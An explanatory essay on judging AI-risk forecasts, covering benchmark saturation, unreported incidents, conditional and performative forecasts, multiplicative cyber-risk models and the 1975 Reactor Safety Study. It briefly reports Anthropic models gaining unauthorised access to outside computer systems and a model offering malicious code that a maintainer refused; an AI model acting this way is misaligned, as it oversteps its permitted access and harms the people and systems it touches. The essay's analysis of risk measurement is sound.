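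Developers sometimes rely on opinion when their models score too high for tests to be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. These employees know the work well, but they have an interest in the company's success, and 16 is a small sample. If one employee in ten disagreed, a random sample of that size would have a 19% chance of including none of them.

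When a harder test replaces an old one, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. OpenAI changed its set of hacking challenges in 2025, and models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set. A forecaster who had predicted a score on the old set could have looked far too optimistic just because the test changed. OpenAI handled this well by running two older models on the new challenges, which let readers compare older and newer models on the same test.

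People also correct results after publishing them. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the survey's median forecast from 6.3 points to 12.6.

The survey's FrontierMath question took its starting and final scores from different sources. The starting score of about 24% was OpenAI's result for its own model, on a benchmark OpenAI had commissioned. Epoch AI had tested the same model and scored it at only 18.7%. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, so using its scores for both gives a rise of 22 points over the year instead of about 17.

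An outdated figure affected the survey's revenue question more. Respondents read that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times the figure respondents had seen. The result was $30.4 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure may explain about 40% of the miss, and the forecasters' low estimate of growth the rest.

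### Incidents that nobody reports

Records of harm have the additional problem that victims and developers may stay silent, or may not know. Anthropic noticed its models' unauthorised access to outside computer systems only in a later review, for example. If an event has probability q, people record a fraction r of real events, and they wrongly record an event in a fraction f of the cases without one, then

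recorded frequency = qr + (1 − q)f

Suppose AI-enabled thefts from banks happen in 20% of months and banks disclose half of them, so the recorded frequency is 10%. Scored against this record, a forecaster who correctly says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, while one who says 10% has a better (lower) 0.09. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of what the record will show, which may differ from what happened.

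For rare events, false reports can matter more than missing ones. If the true annual risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, and investigators wrongly blame people for an epidemic in 1% of the other years, the recorded frequency is 1.3% and more than three quarters of the recorded cases are mistakes.

A change in reporting can also look like a change in risk. In an earlier example, a forecaster expected 10 serious AI incidents and graders counted 18. If 20 incidents happen every year, the count would rise from 10 to 18 when the share reported rose from 50% to 90%. Graders should therefore estimate the reporting rate before they blame the forecaster. For the same reason, a company that discloses more incidents than its rivals isn't necessarily more dangerous.

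### Making settlements more reliable

Written criteria prevent some disputes, but precise wording can miss the point of a question. One Manifold author used the phrase "without hedging", which gave a clear reason to wait before resolving the question but made the result depend on Anthropic's choice of words. Another used "in my best judgment" and could resolve the question quickly, but forecasters then had to predict the author's judgment as well as the model's performance. Asking separate questions about the test result, the company's decision and the harm seems better than looking for one perfect phrase.

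The criteria should also cover the possibility that a company stops reporting. Under the rules of the third Manifold question, it would have been cancelled after six months. But cancelling questions can bias the results. Suppose a risk level has a 40% chance of rising, and the company drops the category in half of the cases in which it would have risen. Only 25% of the answered questions will come out as yes, and a well-calibrated forecaster who said 40% will seem to have overestimated the risk. OpenAI may have removed persuasion for unrelated reasons, since it said it would handle those risks through other policies. Even so, graders should report how many questions they cancelled, and why.

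Independent graders reduce conflicts of interest. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how questions in the AI Digest survey were settled and chose its scoring method. According to the AI Futures Project, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason, but three of his colleagues competed under their own names and came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. There was little room for favouritism on questions settled by published benchmark scores, but more on the CBRN question. It would be safer to give disputed questions to someone who has made no forecast and hasn't seen anyone else's.

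When reasonable graders still disagree, they can publish a score for each plausible outcome, as in the table of OpenAI's risk levels. They can also average these scores, weighting each by the probability that its outcome is the right one. A grader who is 70% sure that the CBRN question deserved a yes would give the 30% forecast a score of 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 0.37, instead of the 0.49 it would get if yes were certain. The weight should reflect doubt about what happened and should not be used to give credit for coming close. A single weight can also hide a sharp disagreement between graders, so it is better to publish the separate scores too.

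Publishing disagreements and corrections lets readers check whether a verdict depends on one contested decision. METR (2026) released two reviews of Anthropic's February report, one of the original text and one that accounted for expected changes, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ. Epoch AI added a note about the OSWorld correction to its table, but the old figure remains further down the page. Graders could also set a date for the official score and recalculate it a year later from the corrected record. This would give forecasters an answer on time and show readers how often the first answer was wrong.

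## Can a forecast be judged if its condition was not met or its warning was heeded?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens, as in "if AI can do X, the annual risk is Y". If AI never becomes able to do X, nobody can score Y.

The 2025 biorisk study contains two such forecasts about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Measured from the 0.3% baseline, the capability adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about nine tenths. That share may be the study's most useful result for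 a government, but it comes from comparing two futures, at most one of which will happen.

### Only one branch gets a score

| What happens | Forecast that a grader can score |
|---|---|
| AI doesn't reach the capability | Neither |
| AI reaches it and nobody adds the safeguards | 1.25% |
| AI reaches it and the safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The first row may well apply. In Active Site's laboratory trial, few novices with AI completed the core tasks, and forecasters expected little improvement in a 2026 repeat. Those tasks didn't include making influenza virus, but most forecasters thought success at them was strongly correlated with the ability to make the virus, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

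Graders could also disagree about whether the condition was met, because the Forecasting Research Institute describes the safeguards in two ways. Only one description requires the leading models to have closed weights, meaning the public can't download them. If companies protect their own models while others release powerful ones for download, one grader could score the 0.4% forecast and another could exclude it.

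A forecaster's score under the condition that occurred doesn't measure their accuracy under the other condition. Suppose two forecasters both give the outcome a 0.4% chance with safeguards, but one gives it a 1.25% chance without them and the other gives it 50%. If the safeguards are in place, both forecasters get the same score.

A forecaster may even get a better score by misstating the risk under a condition that won't be met. Suppose a forecaster believes that the risk is 0.8% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, and a government will add safeguards if the stated risk without them is above 1%. If the forecaster honestly says 0.8%, the government does nothing, and the expected Brier score is 0.0079 (lower is better). If the forecaster says 1.5% instead, the government adds safeguards, so the 1.5% is never checked and only the 0.4% forecast is scored, with an expected score of 0.0040.

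Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every condition that could occur once the forecast is public, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that could not. Ordinary scoring rules generally can't reward counterfactual correctness. One remedy is to choose the condition by lottery and divide the forecast's score by the probability of the condition drawn. If a government used a lottery that skipped safeguards 5% of the time, scores for the forecast of what happens without safeguards would be multiplied by 20, so on average both conditions would count equally. This could work for deciding which companies get a new security tool first, but no responsible government would hold a lottery over protection against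 epidemics.

### When a warning looks like a false alarm

Someone who defends a warning after nothing happened usually needs five premises:

1. The harm was likely if nobody acted.
2. The forecaster said so in time.
3. People acted because of the warning.
4. Their action greatly reduced the risk.
5. The harm didn't occur.

The fifth premise is also true of a groundless warning, so the defence depends on the first four. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then appears to have been wrong. A grader who counts it as a false alarm is comparing a forecast of what would happen without the measures to what happened with them.

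An invented example shows how much evidence the action destroys. Suppose the risk without action was 70% if the warning was sound and 5% if it was groundless, and that acting removes nine tenths of the risk in either case:

| Record | Probability if the warning was sound | Probability if it was groundless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts, no harm | 30% | 95% | 3.2 to 1 for groundless |
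| People act, no harm | 93% | 99.5% | 1.07 to 1 for groundless |
| People act, harm occurs anyway | 7% | 0.5% | 14 to 1 for sound |

If people acted effectively on a warning and nothing happened, the outcome provides almost no evidence about whether the warning was a false alarm or prevented a disaster.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A heeded warning is an example of what *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a "performative" prediction, one that influences the outcome it is about. The influence can also make a prediction come true. If a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, the rate makes default more likely.

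Ordinary scoring assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of outcomes that results when people respond to the forecasting rule θ. The expected penalty, which they call performative risk, is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with the outcomes Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the penalty for one outcome. The forecast therefore appears twice, once in the penalty and once in the distribution of outcomes.

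Suppose a cyberattack has a 20% chance if nobody warns of it, and each percentage point of stated risk prompts precautions that lower the real risk by 0.6 points:

| Stated risk | Real risk after people respond | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.109 |
| 20% | 8% | 0.088 |
| 22.7% | 6.4% | 0.086 |

Only a forecast of 12.5% matches the risk it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because given the outcomes that followed from it, no other forecast would have scored better. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty, which they call performatively optimal, is 22.7%. It exaggerates the risk more than threefold, but it scores better because the precautions make the outcome easier to predict. In this example, it also leads to fewer attacks.

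The Brier score therefore no longer rewards honesty. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that this happens in general when forecasts influence outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent forecast, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

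Forecasters could try to find the stable value by repeatedly revising their forecast to match the risk that resulted from the last one. If they start by stating 20%, the real risk is 8%. Stating 8% raises it to 15.2%, stating 15.2% lowers it to 10.9%, and the forecasts slowly approach 12.5%. If people responded more strongly, with precautions that cut the risk by 1.2 points for each point stated, the forecasts would swing between 20% and 0% forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated revision converges when outcomes aren't too sensitive to the forecast and the penalty has a suitable shape, and that it can fail to converge otherwise.

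Sometimes no unconditional forecast can be correct, because the response to the forecast changes the outcome. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents this outcome, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many. A conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several pollution scenarios.

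This works only if the condition covers every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If people also stay at home voluntarily after reading the forecast, a condition about government policy isn't enough. A published warning about AI and biological weapons could lead developers to add safeguards, but it could also give an attacker the idea of using AI to build one. A forecast conditional on safeguards would account for only the first effect.

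### How can anyone check a heeded warning?

The best protection is to state the assumed safeguards before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives an attack a 60% chance without a software fix and 5% with it, and companies install the fix, the 5% is the forecast to score. If no attack follows, its Brier score is 0.0025. A forecaster who said only "60%" gets a worse score, 0.36. That seems fair, because readers could not have known that the figure assumed nobody would respond. Forecasters can also forecast over short periods, as some did for Covid-19, so that policy has little time to change the result.

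Graders can also check the steps that would lead to the harm. A blocked attempt is evidence that the threat was real, as when a software maintainer refused the malicious code from Claude Mythos 5. But evidence about one step may be weak evidence about the others. After the laboratory trial, forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus much more than their estimates of outbreak risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

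Another test is to compare places that acted on a warning with places that didn't. The best-known case is the year 2000 computer bug. Countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States but had few serious failures, which suggests that some warnings were exaggerated. The comparison is imperfect, though, because those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

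Places that act may also have been in more danger to begin with. Imagine 200 hospitals, half of them attractive targets for hackers, and a defence that halves every hospital's risk:

| Hospitals | With the defence | Attacked | Without it | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Other hospitals | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 17 | 100 | 16 |

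The protected hospitals suffer slightly more attacks overall, although the defence works equally well for both groups, so a grader has to compare hospitals that faced similar threats. For an epidemic, the grader may have nothing to compare, because a safeguard built into a widely used AI model protects every country and a virus can spread to all of them.

Forecasters could excuse any failed forecast by saying "we prevented it" if graders accepted the claim without evidence. Graders should accept it only if the forecaster named the protective action and its expected effect in advance, and people took that action before the harm was due. Otherwise, they should score the forecast as published. Likewise, a sceptic who called the danger negligible can't claim a year without harm as proof if others were reducing the danger during that time.

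### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Some risk models make their conditions explicit by breaking a harm into steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method from the research organisation SaferAI. For deliberate misuse, the basic calculation is

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

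If an attack needs several steps, its chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Four steps at 80% each give 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the attacker has independent alternatives, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their chances of failure. With two methods that each work half the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

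*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to elite state hackers stealing secrets. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.

They first used past incidents, published statistics and expert review to estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk when AI gives attackers no meaningful help. Then they used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to link AI capabilities to the steps of an attack. Experts estimated how likely attackers would be to succeed at each step if they had an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, in which criminals lock up a smaller company's data and demand a ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers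 had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

The last stage was a simulation in which a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. The results form a distribution for the expected annual loss, which reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average but not how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses.

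In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. In the other two, the estimate fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall also came from the method, because their ranges were narrower than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

Multiplying estimates together magnifies the disagreement between human and simulated experts. In the ransom scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower by up to 70%. If their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be lower by a factor of 37.

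Murray and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be read as forecasts of real risk levels. They are better read as conditional forecasts, because the model assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences don't improve. The researchers reasonably suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, that is significant evidence against the model. But its supporters could reply that companies had heeded the warning and improved their security. A record of defensive measures would help to settle the argument, as would checks on individual steps in the model. For example, the model predicts a substantial rise in ransom attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens.

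### Would an expert notice a false estimate?

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them:

| Step of the attack | Original | Falsified | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining administrator powers | 70% | 90% | A little high |
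| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected in the right direction every time, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was only one expert, who knew that some values might be false. The researchers also don't report how the expert reacted to the nine genuine estimates. If the expert had also called most of those too high or too low, the three objections would mean much less.

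The errors in the falsified values also partly cancel. If we treat the estimates as exact probabilities, the product of the three original ones is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 31.5%, and the product of the falsified ones is 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.25, or 19.1%. The falsified total is about 40% too low, but the estimate for the last step is more than 70% too low, so someone who checked only the total would have underestimated the errors in the inputs.

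### Two errors that give the right answer

With other numbers, the errors can cancel completely. Here is an invented forecast of ransom attacks:

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total damage | $200 million | $200 million |

The forecast of total damage is exactly right, but its estimate of the number of attempts is a quarter of the real value and its estimate of the chance of success is four times the real value. These errors matter as soon as one of the real values changes. Suppose a new AI model raises the real chance of success to 40%. A forecaster who learns this but still expects 1,000 attempts will predict $400 million in damage, a quarter of the actual $1.6 billion.

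Conversely, every factor can be right on average while the total is wrong. Suppose that in half of all years there are 100 attempts with a 10% chance of success, and in the other half there are 500 with a 50% chance. Multiplying the averages, 300 attempts and 30%, gives 90 successful attacks a year, but the true average is (10 + 250)/2, or 130. Attackers may well try more often when success is more likely, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture this link.

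### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers have multiplied probabilities in this way for decades. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents nuclear power as one of the industries that AI developers should learn from. The nuclear industry's most famous early risk model is the Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975.

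The study traced how failures of pumps and valves could combine with people's mistakes to melt a reactor's core, and estimated the probability of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's general method but couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

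Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve stuck open, creating a small leak. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

The accident strongly supported the study's account of how a core might melt, but its bearing on the study's probability estimate is harder to judge. By then, US power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years is 2%. At 1 in 1,000 it is 33%, so the accident favours the higher figure by about 17 to 1. But the 1 in 1,000 figure was chosen after the accident. The study had also analysed two plants whose designs differed from Three Mile Island's,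 and it may not have counted a partial melt that operators stopped as a core melt. The evidence suggests that the study's estimate was too low for reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, but doesn't show by how much.

The study's finding about small leaks had led to little change before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. If regulators had used the study and the Ohio incident to retrain operators everywhere, the accident might not have happened, and the study's concern about small leaks might have looked like a false alarm.
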